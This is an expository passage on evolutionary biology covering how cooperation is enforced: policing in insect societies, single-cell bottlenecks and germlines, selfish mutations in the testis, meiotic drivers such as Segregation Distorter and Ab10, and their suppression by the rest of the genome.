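Ågren and colleagues argue that enforcement is central to cooperation at every level of life, from genomes to partnerships between species. They define enforcement as any action that evolved at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour within a cooperative alliance. Their strongest cases involve unrelated partners, where kinship can't explain cooperation. Each generation of bobtail squid takes in the glowing bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* from seawater and uses its light to hunt and hide. The squid harms strains that don't glow, and nearly all the bacteria it keeps cooperate. Ågren and colleagues also modelled several systems, including early replicating molecules, simple bodies and insect colonies. Enforcement evolved in all of them under a wide range of conditions, although it could fail to evolve when it greatly reduced the enforcer's fitness.

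Ågren, Davies and Foster's definition covers more than policing, including apoptosis, the inheritance of mitochondria from only one parent, and leaving a bad partner for a better one. Engelhardt and Taborsky accepted the main argument but objected to using one word for so much. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) replied that they saw no merit in the objection. However, a survey that counts so many mechanisms is likely to find some of them in every cooperative system, which doesn't show that members police each other in all of those systems.

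The rival view is that high relatedness had to come first. *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality* (Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues, 2008) compared how often females mate in 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants. In all eight lineages that had independently evolved such societies, the ancestral females mated with one male, and mating with several males evolved later. Early workers were therefore full sisters and, according to the kinship argument, should not have policed each other.

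The biologist E. O. Wilson objected, in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, that the study left out many lineages that never evolved such societies. His objection is fair, because if single mating is also common among solitary insects, finding it at the origin of every society is weak evidence that it caused them. The study still makes it unlikely that policing due to multiple mating produced the first workers.

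The study of ancestral monogamy and the work on enforced altruism, both co-written by Ratnieks, are compatible. Ratnieks and Wenseleers found little evidence that coercion started insect societies, although it now keeps most workers from reproducing. Ågren and colleagues likewise accept that permanent multicellular bodies evolved only where groups formed from clones. So high relatedness probably came first in both bodies and insect colonies, and enforcement allowed cooperation to persist as bodies grew larger or queens took more mates. Partnerships between species can't have followed this order, because the partners were never kin.

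### Who polices the police?

Police pay for their work while the whole group benefits, so a member that cooperates but leaves policing to others can do better than its groupmates. Economists and biologists call this second-order defection. Frank models it with groups that interact twice. Cooperators can pay to expel cheaters after the first round, and those that remain do better in the second. Policing spreads if

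*c* < *K*(*d* − *r*)/(1 − *d*)

where *c* is the cost of policing, *d* is the cost of cooperating and *K* is the weight of the second round relative to the first. Members that don't police still do better within their own group, but groups with more police are more productive. Low relatedness again favours policing, because cheating is then more common.

The problem is smaller when policing takes little effort or benefits the members that do it. A honeybee worker that eats a sister's egg gets a meal, and the colony may raise a brother, who is closer kin, in place of the nephew. In some species the members that police also lay eggs, so policing removes their rivals' offspring. Frank also shows that members with more strength or resources should do most of the policing, because the same effort reduces their fitness by a smaller fraction, and that even a small advantage can shift nearly all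 of the policing to them.

Immune cells, like liver cells, work for the body but leave no descendants in the next generation. They multiply quickly when they detect a threat, and mutations can turn them into leukaemias and lymphomas. They can also attack healthy tissue. The thymus, the organ where T cells mature, destroys most of those that react strongly to the body's own proteins, and regulatory T cells restrain many of those that escape. When these controls fail, autoimmune disease can result.

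Policing also selects for better cheaters. In Frank's first model, if competing does a member no harm, policing makes members put more effort into competing, because part of that effort now goes into evading the policing. If competing harms the member that does it, strong policing can remove the benefit of competing. But members put less effort into policing as competition declines, so a group can keep some competition and some policing indefinitely.

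Insect workers have evolved several ways to evade policing. Some Asian honeybee workers lay their eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that eats their eggs. Workers of a parasitic lineage of Cape honeybees enter colonies of another subspecies and lay eggs that the host workers don't remove, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. According to Ågren and colleagues, worker lineages that escape policing in this way can devastate apiaries and cause colonies to collapse.

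## Single-cell bottlenecks and separate germlines

A bee lineage that evades policing can spread from hive to hive, but a tumour that evades the immune system normally dies with its host, partly because of how animals reproduce. Most animals start life as a single cell, the fertilised egg, which is the narrowest possible bottleneck. Many also have a separate germline, a group of cells that the embryo sets aside early to make eggs or sperm. The other cells of the body, the soma, then leave no descendants in the next generation.

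Single-cell bottlenecks and separate germlines have different effects, though biologists often discuss them together. With a bottleneck, each new body grows from one cell, so its cells start out genetically identical, wherever in the parent that first cell came from. A separate germline keeps mutations in the skin, gut or liver from reaching the offspring, however many cells the offspring grows from. A tree has a bottleneck but no germline set aside early. It grows from one fertilised cell, but its flowers form on branches that may have been growing for decades, so a mutation in a branch can get into the seeds.

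### What a single founding cell does

Suppose a body grows from one cell to a billion, which takes about a billion divisions in 30 rounds. If each division has a one in a million chance of producing a daughter cell with a cheating mutation, about 1,000 such mutations arise. Cells that mutate early leave many descendants, so about 15,000 cells carry a cheating mutation by the end, even if mutants grow no faster than their neighbours. An offspring that grows from one randomly chosen cell has a 1 in 67,000 chance of inheriting a cheating mutation. Even if the mutants outgrew their neighbours and became 100 times as common, more than 99.8 percent of offspring would start without one.

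Some organisms instead reproduce by splitting or budding, so that many cells found each offspring. If the founders are a random sample of the parent's cells, the original 15,000 mutants give these results:

| Founding cells | Chance that at least one is a cheater | Cheaters' share of the founders in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | about 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 78% | about 0.002% |

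If one of the 1,000 cells that found a body is a cheater, it has 999 cooperators to exploit. If cheaters multiply ten times as much as cooperators in each generation, and each new body starts from a representative sample of the last, the cheaters' share rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, then 9 percent, then 50 percent. A cheater that founds a body alone has no cooperators to exploit, and its body has to compete with bodies made of cooperators.

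If a share *p* of the parent's cells are cheaters and *N* cells found each offspring, the variance in the cheaters' share among offspring is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, which is 1/*N* of the total variance. The rest is within offspring, where selection favours cheaters. This within-offspring portion is 90 percent with ten founding cells and zero with one, until new mutations arise.

Grosberg and Strathmann (2007), in *The Evolution of Multicellularity*, argue that a body made only of cheaters would at best do as well as a normal one and would probably do worse, especially in species with many specialised cell types. They also describe an exception, in which a mutation might make cells cheat only among cells that lack it. Such cells could build a normal body by themselves, so a single-cell bottleneck would not remove them, and the mutation could spread through the whole population if it had no other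 harmful effect.

The number of founders matters less if they are close kin. Grosberg and Strathmann cite a 1994 model by Alexey Kondrashov in which an offspring founded by many cells has hardly more internal variation than one founded by a single cell, as long as the founders share a recent ancestor. Founders are likely to share one in plants, because rigid walls hold plant cells next to their relatives. Animal cells move more, so a bud can collect cells from distant lineages.

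Some animals nevertheless go a long time without a bottleneck. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of corals, buds every few days and reproduces sexually only occasionally. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) describes strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* that have reproduced only by splitting for decades in laboratories. These worms seem to function as well as sexual strains, although individuals from asexual flatworm populations carry more varied mitochondrial DNA. Nobody has followed competing cell lineages in such animals closely enough to tell whether cheaters are accumulating, and even a rare sexual generation would make bodies clonal again.

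Bottlenecks may also have evolved for reasons unrelated to cheating. Sexual reproduction requires a single-cell stage so that an egg and a sperm can fuse. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* offers another explanation, based on a mathematical model. A group that releases single cells stays as large as possible and so keeps the advantages of size. A bottleneck limits cheaters in the same way regardless of why it evolved.

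### Buss's theory and the models of Michod and Roze

In 1987, the biologist Leo Buss argued in his book *The Evolution of Individuality* that conflict between cell lineages had shaped how animals develop. In his account, some lineages forced others to specialise and so stop reproducing. Setting the germline aside early then kept later mutants out of the eggs and sperm. Buss thought plants did not need this protection because their cell walls stop a mutant lineage from moving through the body.

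Seger (1988) reviewed Buss's *The Evolution of Individuality* and found its argument interesting, but doubted that enough genetic variation arises inside a developing embryo to support it. He said only explicit mathematical models could settle the question. He also thought Buss's evidence from slime moulds might mislead, because their cells gather from different places, while an embryo's cells all come from a single cell.

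Grosberg and Strathmann give an example of what Buss missed by leaving out the bottleneck. A cell in an early embryo can grow a cilium, a beating hair that helps the embryo swim but keeps the cell from dividing. Buss argued that the cell should not grow one. But the cells of an early embryo are clones, so by Hamilton's rule it should, as long as the other cells gain more than it loses.

Richard Michod and Denis Roze developed models of this kind in papers published between 1997 and 2001. *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* (Michod, 2022) describes the basic version. A group of cells grows from a single cell for a time *t*. One gene determines whether a cell cooperates or defects. Cooperators mutate into defectors at a rate *μ* per division, and defectors divide *b* times as fast as cooperators. Groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. A second gene affects how the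 group develops, and one version of it creates a germline that divides for less time than the soma. The drawback is that germline cells no longer help with the work of the body.

In one example, the mutation rate *μ* is 0.003, defectors divide *b* = 1.1 times as fast as cooperators, and cells divide for 40 units of time in the soma but only 5 in the germline. If cooperators divide once per unit of time, a defector present from the start leaves 16 (2⁴) times as many descendants as a cooperator in the soma, but only about 1.4 times as many in the germline. A cooperator's line of descent has an 11 percent chance of mutating in the soma and a 1.5 percent chance in the germline.

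Groups with a germline therefore pass on fewer defectors. The gene for a germline tends to occur in the same cells as the gene for cooperation, and the two spread together. In the example, cooperators increased from almost none to over 90 percent of the population. The heritability of group fitness, which measures how closely offspring groups match their parent groups in success, rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

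Other versions of the model let the number of founding cells evolve, and selfish mutations can then favour small numbers, including a single cell. In a version with programmed cell death instead of a germline, cooperators disappeared once mutants divided about 7 percent faster than normal cells. The gene for cell death then couldn't spread, because no cooperation was left for it to protect.

How well the models apply to real bodies depends on the mutation rate. The models use a rate of 0.003, which is 3,000 times the rate in the example of the billion-cell body. Michod and Nedelcu explain in *Cooperation and conflict during the unicellular–multicellular and prokaryotic–eukaryotic transitions* that this is the rate for a whole microbial genome, applied in the models to a single gene that represents all cooperative functions. The ancestors of multicellular organisms may have mutated more often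 than modern microbes, but Grosberg and Strathmann see little evidence that cheating mutations are common enough to make a bottleneck ineffective.

Michod and Nedelcu also report that a gene for a germline can spread when mutations harm both the cell and the group. The models therefore show that selfish cells could have favoured a germline, but so could ordinary harmful mutations.

### Plants, corals and other bodies without an early germline

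Corals, sponges and flatworms have mobile cells but no early germline, and they make eggs and sperm from stem cells that also produce body tissue. This does not fit the prediction that, if germlines evolved to stop selfish cells, they should be most common in organisms whose cells can move. Howe and colleagues list only a few groups of animals with a strict, early separation, including vertebrates, molluscs, and the group that contains insects and roundworms. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the germline is separate after four rounds of division. An embryo that loses its germline cells grows into an adult without eggs or sperm, whereas some starfish can regrow their gonads.

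Corals and flatworms manage without an early germline, and cell walls can't explain why, because animal cells have none. Grosberg and Strathmann conclude that complex bodies can evolve without an early germline even if their cells move. An early germline might still have helped particular lineages, but it can't have been a general requirement for keeping cells cooperative.

Biologists disagree about how late plants separate their reproductive cells. *Do plants have a segregated germline?* treats the timing as a continuum from the two-cell stage to late in development. The later it happens, the more mutations from the rest of the plant can reach the seeds. *Somatic mutations inferred from RNA-seq data highlight the contribution of replication timing* describes a hypothesis that mutant lineages sometimes benefit the whole plant, because competition between its cells may help it adapt to herbicides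 or to animals that eat it.

In *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* (2016), Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues raise a more basic objection to Buss's theory, that the single-cell bottleneck already provides most of the protection against mutants. A germline adds protection only against mutants that arise and reach the eggs or sperm within one generation. Radzvilavicius and colleagues doubt that this added protection would often be enough to make a germline evolve.

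### Protecting DNA and mitochondria

A germline might instead protect the quality of the DNA that parents pass on. Cells that divide less make fewer copying errors, and women are born with all their egg cells. But sperm don't fit this explanation well. Radzvilavicius and colleagues note that a man's sperm have gone through about 30 cell divisions at puberty and 400 by age 30.

Sperm DNA changes slowly even though the cells that produce sperm divide many times. *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline* (Neville, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that blood cells accumulate single-letter mutations 7.6 times as fast as sperm do. The male germline thus protects its DNA well, but not simply by avoiding division. Plants don't set aside a germline early, but according to *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?*, they protect their DNA by limiting the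 number of cell divisions in the growing tips that form flowers. Protecting DNA is a good reason to look after the cells that lead to offspring, but it doesn't explain why only some lineages set those cells aside in the embryo.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues think mitochondria, which have their own DNA, explain why some organisms set eggs aside early in development and others make them late. When a cell divides, chance gives one daughter more of the mutant mitochondria than the other. After many divisions, some cells have fewer mutant mitochondria than the fertilised egg had, and eggs made from these cells can produce healthier offspring, which favours making eggs late. But each division also adds copying errors. If these are frequent enough, hardly any cell stays free of them, and it is better to set eggs aside early.

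In their model, a higher rate of copying errors favoured an early germline, while a larger number of tissues did not. They suggest that active animals replace their tissues faster and so make more errors, while plants and corals make few enough that they can form a germline later. This explanation fits the distribution of germlines better than Buss's theory does. However, they chose the model's numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than to match particular species, so the model shows only that the mechanism could work.

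*Epigenetic inheritance systems contribute to the evolution of a germline* proposes another cause of separate germlines. Cells can inherit changes in how their genes are switched on or off, and they lose some useful changes when they specialise. Bodies then do better if their offspring come from cells that kept those changes. Because several plausible explanations don't involve conflict, there is little reason to think that selfish cells were the main cause of germlines. However, a germline that evolved for another reason would still keep selfish cells out of the next generation.

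### Stem cells that take over a partner's reproduction

The sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* lives in colonies of small, genetically identical animals joined by blood vessels. New buds replace the adults every week, and stem cells travel through the blood into the buds, where they make eggs and sperm. When two related colonies touch, their blood vessels can fuse. *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition* reports that one colony's stem cells then outcompete the other's and take over reproduction in both. The outcome is repeatable and heritable, and it lasts even if the colonies are later separated.

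Breeding experiments can reveal such a takeover. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes one in which researchers let colonies with different pigment genes fuse for a few days, separated them, and then crossed each with a colony that had neither of the dominant pigment genes. Some offspring had the former partner's pigment, so they must have come from stem cells the partner had left behind. Colonies kept producing these foreign offspring for 15 budding generations, and in a few cases all of a colony's offspring were foreign.

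Howe and colleagues add that some strains stop contributing to body tissue after fusion and survive only as stem cells and in the gonads. These strains use a body that their partner maintains. A bottleneck doesn't remove them, because they cheat only after fusing and can build a normal colony from a single cell. They fit the exception that Grosberg and Strathmann describe.

The main defence is to avoid fusing with strangers. *Botryllus* has a recognition system that mostly limits fusion to clones and close kin. As in the *Neurospora* experiments, preventing fusion keeps a cheater away from unrelated cooperators. When relatives do fuse, the winning colony still passes on many of the loser's genes, because the two colonies share them.

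### Selfish mutations in the testis

Cells can compete inside one person's germline. The stem cells that produce sperm divide throughout a man's adult life. On average, a normal division leaves one new stem cell and one cell that goes on to make sperm. *New insights into the generation and role of de novo mutations* explains that some mutations seem to shift this balance slightly towards making two stem cells. If a mutant left an average of 1.01 stem cells per division instead of 1, it would leave about 40 stem cells after the roughly 370 divisions between puberty and age 30, compared with 1 for a normal stem cell.

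In *Cellular correlates of selfish spermatogonial selection*, Maher, Rajpert-De Meyts and colleagues (2016) call this process selfish spermatogonial selection, after spermatogonia, the cells that give rise to sperm. The best-known mutations strengthen growth signals. In a child, they cause disorders such as achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, and Apert syndrome, in which bones of the skull fuse too early. *Selfish Spermatogonial Selection* notes that researchers have found related mutations in a rare testicular tumour of older men.

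According to *SMAD4 mutations causing Myhre syndrome are under positive selection*, the new mutation in these disorders always comes from the father, and fathers of affected children are on average two to seven years older than other fathers. The disorders are also up to 1,000 times more common than ordinary mutation rates predict, according to Neville and colleagues.

Neville and colleagues sequenced 81 sperm samples from 57 men aged 24 to 75. They found 40 genes in which selection had favoured mutations in the testis, 31 of them previously unknown. They used the same kind of comparison that had revealed selection in healthy skin and oesophagus. Across all protein-coding genes the ratio was 1.07, so selection accounted for about 6.5 percent of the protein-changing substitutions. The share of affected sperm rose with age:

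| Share of sperm | Age 30 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| With a known driver mutation | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| With a likely disease-causing mutation | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Expected to have a disease-causing mutation without selection | 0.73% | 1.6% |

On average across the men, 3.3 percent of sperm had a likely disease-causing mutation. Ordinary mutation explained about a third of these, and known driver genes explained another third. The rest remain unexplained, though Neville and colleagues expect to find more driver genes. The risk to children may be smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the mutations could prevent fertilisation or end a pregnancy.

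A separate germline offers no protection here, since the competition takes place inside it. The bottleneck does help, because a child who inherits one of these mutations has it in every cell, and a severe disorder makes the child less likely to have children. Of the 31 genes in which disabling mutations were unusually common in sperm, 27 had fewer such mutations than expected in the general population. The four exceptions include *MIB1*, in which disabling mutations apparently do too little harm for selection among people to remove them as fast as the testis produces them.

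### Growth within one lifetime

A separate germline keeps a cheating mutation in a man's skin out of his sperm, but it doesn't stop the mutant cells from multiplying and killing him. Neville and colleagues found known driver mutations in 1 to 3 percent of sperm from middle-aged and older men, a much smaller share than in the cells of healthy skin or oesophagus.

Other features of the body have to limit that growth. *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* suggests that the way tissues renew themselves is one of them. In many tissues, a stem cell's descendants specialise in several steps and eventually stop dividing. A mutation in one of the later cells usually disappears when that cell's descendants wear out, unless the mutation also restores the ability to keep dividing.

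Over many generations, the barrier gives bodies an advantage over tumours. Howe and colleagues point out that genes for better defences pass through the germline, so selection can keep improving them, while cancers, except for transmissible ones, have to start again in each new body.

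## Selfish genetic elements and their suppression by other genes

A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission without helping the organism, and often harms it. Unlike most cancers, it can pass to the next generation through eggs and sperm. Segregation Distorter in fruit flies is one of the best-studied examples.

### Fair inheritance and two ways to break it

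Animals and plants inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so they have two versions of most genes. Meiosis, the pair of cell divisions that leads to eggs and sperm, puts one version of each gene into each egg or sperm, and each version normally enters half of them. If neither version can improve these odds, a gene can spread only by affecting the body it is in or that body's relatives. A gene that enters more than half of the eggs or sperm is called a driver, a term unrelated to the driver mutations of cancer.

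*Selfish genetic elements, genetic conflict, and evolutionary innovation* (Werren, 2011) outlines how Segregation Distorter kills rival sperm. Its shortened RanGAP protein spreads to all the developing sperm and collects in the nucleus, where RanGAP doesn't normally belong. Sperm have to pack their DNA very tightly as they mature. This packing fails in sperm whose chromosome has many copies of a repeated sequence called Responder, so they don't develop properly. The chromosome with Segregation Distorter has few of these repeats, so the sperm that inherit it survive.

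Some meiotic drivers use a poison and an antidote. Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders (2018) studied *wtf13*, a driver of this kind in fission yeast, in *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry*. Its poison reaches all the spores a cell produces, but its antidote stays in the spores that inherit the gene, so the others die.

Drivers can exploit egg formation without killing anything. Female meiosis produces four cells, and usually only one of them leads to an egg. In maize the four cells lie in a row, and the egg comes from the one at a particular end. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, describe how a variant of maize chromosome 10, called Ab10, gets into that cell more often than its rival:

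1. Before the first division, each chromosome copies itself into two strands, and matching chromosomes swap pieces. After a swap, each chromosome can have one strand with Ab10's "knobs", which are huge blocks of repeated DNA, and one strand without them.
2. Ab10 also has genes for kinesins, motor proteins that move along the fibres that pull chromosomes apart. The kinesins attach to the knobs.
3. In the second division, the kinesins pull the knobbed strands quickly to the outer ends of the row, where the egg will form.

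A plant with one copy of Ab10 passes it to about 70 to 83 percent of its offspring through its eggs. Without a swap, Ab10 has the usual 50 percent chance of being passed on. If the pulling always worked, a suitable swap would have to happen in 40 to 66 percent of cells to produce these figures.

### When a driver spreads

A rare driver is nearly always paired with a normal version of the gene, because two carriers seldom mate. In a population of constant size, each individual contributes on average two eggs or sperm that become offspring. A normal gene enters half of them, so it leaves one copy of itself. If a driver enters a share *k* and its carriers lose a fraction *c* of their fitness, it leaves 2*k*(1 − *c*) copies. It spreads when

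2*k*(1 − *c*) > 1

which means that *c* must be below 1 − 1/(2*k*).

| Share of eggs or sperm with the driver (*k*) | Highest cost at which it still spreads |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% |

Here *k* is the average for both sexes. A driver that enters all of a male's sperm but half of a female's eggs has a *k* of 75 percent, so it spreads if it reduces its carriers' fitness by less than one third.

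A sperm killer can reduce a male's offspring by leaving him with fewer sperm. If killing half of his sperm also halved his offspring, the killer would leave 2 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 copy through him and gain nothing. Werren notes that killers typically act in males, which make far more sperm than they need, so the surviving sperm can fertilise most of the eggs the dead sperm would have reached.

How common a driver becomes depends on how much it harms individuals with two copies. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, analyses a driver that does no harm in individuals with one copy, enters a share (1 + *δ*)/2 of their eggs and sperm, and lowers fitness by *s* in individuals with two copies. If *δ* is smaller than *s*, the driver settles at a frequency of *δ*/*s*. A driver that enters 60 percent of eggs and sperm (*δ* = 0.2) and halves the fitness of individuals with two copies (*s* = 0.5) therefore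 settles at 40 percent. At that frequency, 16 percent of the population have two copies, and average fitness is 8 percent lower than without the driver.

Some real drivers seem to be in this kind of balance. Maize plants with two copies of Ab10 produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen, and only about 6 percent of maize lines have it. Male house mice that carry a driver called the t-haplotype pass it to 90 to 100 percent of their offspring, but mice with two copies die or are sterile. In wild populations, up to about 30 percent of mice carry it.

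### The parliament of genes

In his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that the rest of the genome should keep drivers in check. Most genes are on different chromosomes from the driver, so they don't benefit from its success in meiosis, but they are passed on less often when it harms its carriers. A mutation that suppresses the driver can therefore spread if it arises in any of these genes. They greatly outnumber the genes that benefit from drive, so suppressors have many places to arise. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority unites against a member that pursues its own advantage.

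A suppressor can spread without benefiting the population. In Veller's example, a parent with one copy of the driver passes it to 60 percent of offspring, or to 50 percent if the parent also has a suppressor. Offspring that inherit the suppressor are therefore less likely to inherit the driver, and are slightly fitter on average. By Veller's formula, this gives the suppressor an advantage of about 2 percent per generation.

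In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a selfish gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80 percent of a male's offspring can be daughters. Biologists rarely see this skew because *Nmy*, a gene on another chromosome, suppresses *Dox*. *Nmy* is an altered copy of *Dox* whose RNA folds back on itself into a hairpin. The cell cuts the hairpin into short pieces that match the RNA from *Dox* and silence it.

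In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) tested Leigh's argument with mathematical models and simulations. They considered distorters, genes that raise their own transmission by changing a trait of the organism, such as its ratio of sons to daughters. In their basic model, a suppressor spreads if it harms the organism less than the distortion does. Harmful distorters therefore cause suppressors to spread, and the distorters then disappear, generally sooner if they are more harmful. Distorters too mild to favour a suppressor can persist, but selection tends to make them stronger until suppressors can spread.

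A distorter can still do harm while the population waits for a suppressor to arise. Scott and West therefore divided the genome into a "cabal" of genes that would gain from a given distortion and a "commonwealth" of genes that would not. Suppose that the cabal makes up a fraction *θ* of the genome, and that new distorters and suppressors are equally likely to arise at any suitable gene. If they then spread quickly, a distorter goes unsuppressed for a fraction

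*θ*/(1 − *θ*)

of the time. The size of the genome cancels out, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors. In women, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters, on the X chromosomes and in the mitochondria, make up about 4 percent of the genome, which gives a figure of about 4 percent of the time. A cabal of half the genome would distort the trait all the time.

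Evidence from flies largely agrees with the models. Most species with a driver on the X chromosome also have suppressors, on the Y and on the other chromosomes. Populations of *D. simulans* with stronger drivers tend to have more suppression, and suppressors evolved in laboratory populations with a driver. In one butterfly species, a suppressor of another kind of sex-ratio distorter spread through a population in about five generations.

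Scott and West's conclusion doesn't cover every driver, however. They leave out Segregation Distorter because it gains by killing sperm without changing a trait such as the sex ratio. In their view, any harm to the fly is also bad for Segregation Distorter, so selection on the whole genome should reduce that harm. This is true of side effects, but selection on the driver won't stop it from killing rival sperm, because that is how it gains.

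### Where suppression fails or comes from rivals

Some drivers seem to have long escaped suppression. According to Presgraves and colleagues, extensive surveys have found no clear suppressor of the mouse t-haplotype or of a sex-ratio driver in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, although both appear to be ancient. The reason is unknown, but it may be that few mutations can block some drivers without harming the organism. *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives* gives an example from poison-antidote systems, where a mutation that blocked the antidote but left the poison active would kill its carriers.

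Selection also favours mutations that strengthen drive in genes close to a driver, because these genes usually enter the same sperm or egg as the driver. A gene near Segregation Distorter was first known as an enhancer of its drive but can also drive by itself. The t-haplotype contains at least four driving genes that evolved independently.

Such an alliance is vulnerable when chromosomes swap pieces. If a swap put the killer gene of Segregation Distorter next to a long row of Responder repeats, the resulting chromosome would destroy itself. Inversions, which are flipped stretches of chromosome, prevent most swaps, and the t-haplotype has five of them. But inversions also keep selection from separating the driver from nearby harmful mutations, which accumulate over time.

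The X and Y chromosomes hardly swap pieces with each other, which may make them especially prone to drive. Biologists have found more than 20 independent drivers on the sex chromosomes of *Drosophila* species and only one elsewhere. But part of this difference must be due to detection, because a brood of mostly daughters is easy to notice.

A gene on the matching chromosome, next to the rival version of the driver, loses copies whenever the driver is inherited in the rival's place. Veller asked whether suppressors are more likely to come from there or from other chromosomes. In the example of a driver carried by 40 percent of chromosomes, a suppressor right next to the rival has an advantage of about 8 percent per generation, four times that of a suppressor on another chromosome. But 40 percent of new suppressors near the driver's location arise on the driver's own chromosome. These disable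 the driver but stay linked to its harmful effects, so they almost always die out. Overall, a new suppressor near the driver's location is about 2.5 times as likely to become established as one on another chromosome.

Other chromosomes have many more genes, which can outweigh this difference. If chromosomes are equally long and never swap pieces, most suppressors come from other chromosomes when the number of chromosomes in a set is greater than

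1 + 1/(2*δ*)

If a driver enters 60 percent of eggs and sperm, a genome needs only four chromosomes for suppression to come mostly from chromosomes other than the driver's. If the driver enters 52.5 percent, the genome needs 12. Swapping lowers these numbers because it weakens the advantage of suppressors on the driver's chromosome. Strong drive thus makes suppression from other chromosomes relatively more likely. A suppressor elsewhere in the genome benefits when it ends up in eggs or sperm without the driver, and suppression separates the two more often when drive is stronger. The result surprised Veller, since a strong driver might be expected to harm mainly its direct rivals.

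The balance shifts the other way when suppression lowers fitness. If the suppressor in the example lowered fitness by 3 percent, it could not spread from another chromosome, where its advantage is only 2 percent, but it could still spread if it sat next to the driver's rival. Fair inheritance may then depend on the few genes that compete directly with the driver, and Leigh's majority would contribute little.

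A suppressor can itself be selfish. Bravo Núñez and colleagues found that *wtf18-2*, a gene that arose in laboratory yeast, makes an antidote to the poison of *wtf13* but no poison of its own. The antidote saves only the spores that inherit *wtf18-2*, and spores with neither gene still die. *wtf18-2* therefore weakens one driver while increasing its own transmission.

### Why mitochondria come from one parent

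If both parents contributed mitochondria to an embryo, mitochondria with different DNA would compete inside the same cells. A variant that multiplied faster could then spread through the population even if it produced less energy. In most animals and plants, only the mother passes on mitochondria, so a harmful variant stays in the female line that it harms. Other selfish genetic elements also do best in species that reproduce sexually and mate with non-relatives, because this gives them new genomes to enter.

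According to *Selfish genetic elements*, a review of the field, biologists still widely believe that inheritance from one parent evolved to prevent such competition, although some dispute this. This form of inheritance also creates a new conflict, because mitochondria gain nothing from male reproduction.

The effect is easiest to see in plants that make both seeds and pollen. On average, a plant passes on as many copies of its nuclear genes through pollen as through seeds, so a nuclear mutation that stopped pollen production would have to double the number of seeds to be passed on as often as before. A mitochondrial mutation with the same effect spreads if it raises seed production at all, since pollen normally carries no mitochondria to the next generation. Such mutations have arisen in many plant species, and in many of these, nuclear genes called restorers have evolved that let the plants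 make working pollen again. Biologists often discover both the mutation and the restorer only when they cross plants from different species and the offspring inherit the mutation without the matching restorer.

In animals, a mitochondrial mutation that harms only males can persist because selection acts on mitochondria only through females. Biologists call this the Mother's Curse. One example is a mutation that causes Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, an eye disease that mainly affects men. A woman who emigrated from France to Quebec in the 17th century passed it to many of her descendants.

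### Traces of past drivers

A driver tends to become hard to detect once it has replaced all its rivals or been suppressed, because it no longer changes the share of offspring that inherit it. It then accumulates mutations and decays unless it evolves a new way to drive. Presgraves and colleagues argue that these episodes leave traces in the genome, including multi-copy genes found in only a few related species. *Dox* belongs to one such family. *D. simulans* has five of these genes on its X chromosome, and two close relatives have 12 each, though the three species separated only about 250,000 years ago. More distant relatives have none.

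Such marks led to a successful prediction about *D. melanogaster*, whose X chromosome has many copies of a gene called *Stellate* and whose Y has many copies of a gene that silences it. Males that lack the silencing gene are sterile, but males that lack both genes are fertile, so a fly seems to need neither. In 1992, Laurence Hurst proposed that *Stellate* was a relic of a driver. Experiments published in 2025 confirmed that *Stellate* can distort the sex ratio, and that the effect depends on how active the gene is.

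*Stellate* also suggests that suppression may reduce fitness more than Scott and West assume. Flies draw on the same supply of small RNAs to silence *Stellate* and transposable elements, DNA sequences that copy themselves around the genome, and silencing *Stellate* takes up much of that supply. The species seems to have evolved to produce more of the silencing machinery in response.

Past drive may also explain why the DNA of centromeres, the places where the cell's fibres attach to a chromosome, evolves unusually fast, as do many of the proteins that bind to it. This speed is surprising because separating chromosomes is an old and vital task. In mice, larger centromeres bind more of these proteins and get into the egg more often. If centromeres repeatedly evolve to get into the egg more often and the proteins evolve to restore equal odds, both should keep changing. Zanders (2022), in *What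 can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel’s law?*, warns that changes which restore equal odds could make organisms less healthy or fertile.

Genes that help the organism can leave the same statistical pattern as drivers, so rapid change alone doesn't prove drive. Three searches of fly genomes have found many candidates, but by the end of 2025 experiments had confirmed the role of only one, a sperm-packing protein that suppresses a sex-ratio driver. Weak drivers are especially hard to confirm. A driver that enters 51 percent of eggs and sperm and doesn't harm its carriers would rise from 1 in 10,000 copies of a gene to half of them in about 460 generations. A researcher would need to test almost 20,000 offspring to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it in a breeding experiment.

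## Transposable elements and the defences of host genomes

A driver spreads by getting into more than half of a parent's eggs or sperm. A transposable element gains a similar advantage by adding copies of itself elsewhere in the genome. A parent with one copy passes it to half of its offspring. If the element has also copied itself into another chromosome, three quarters of the offspring inherit at least one copy.

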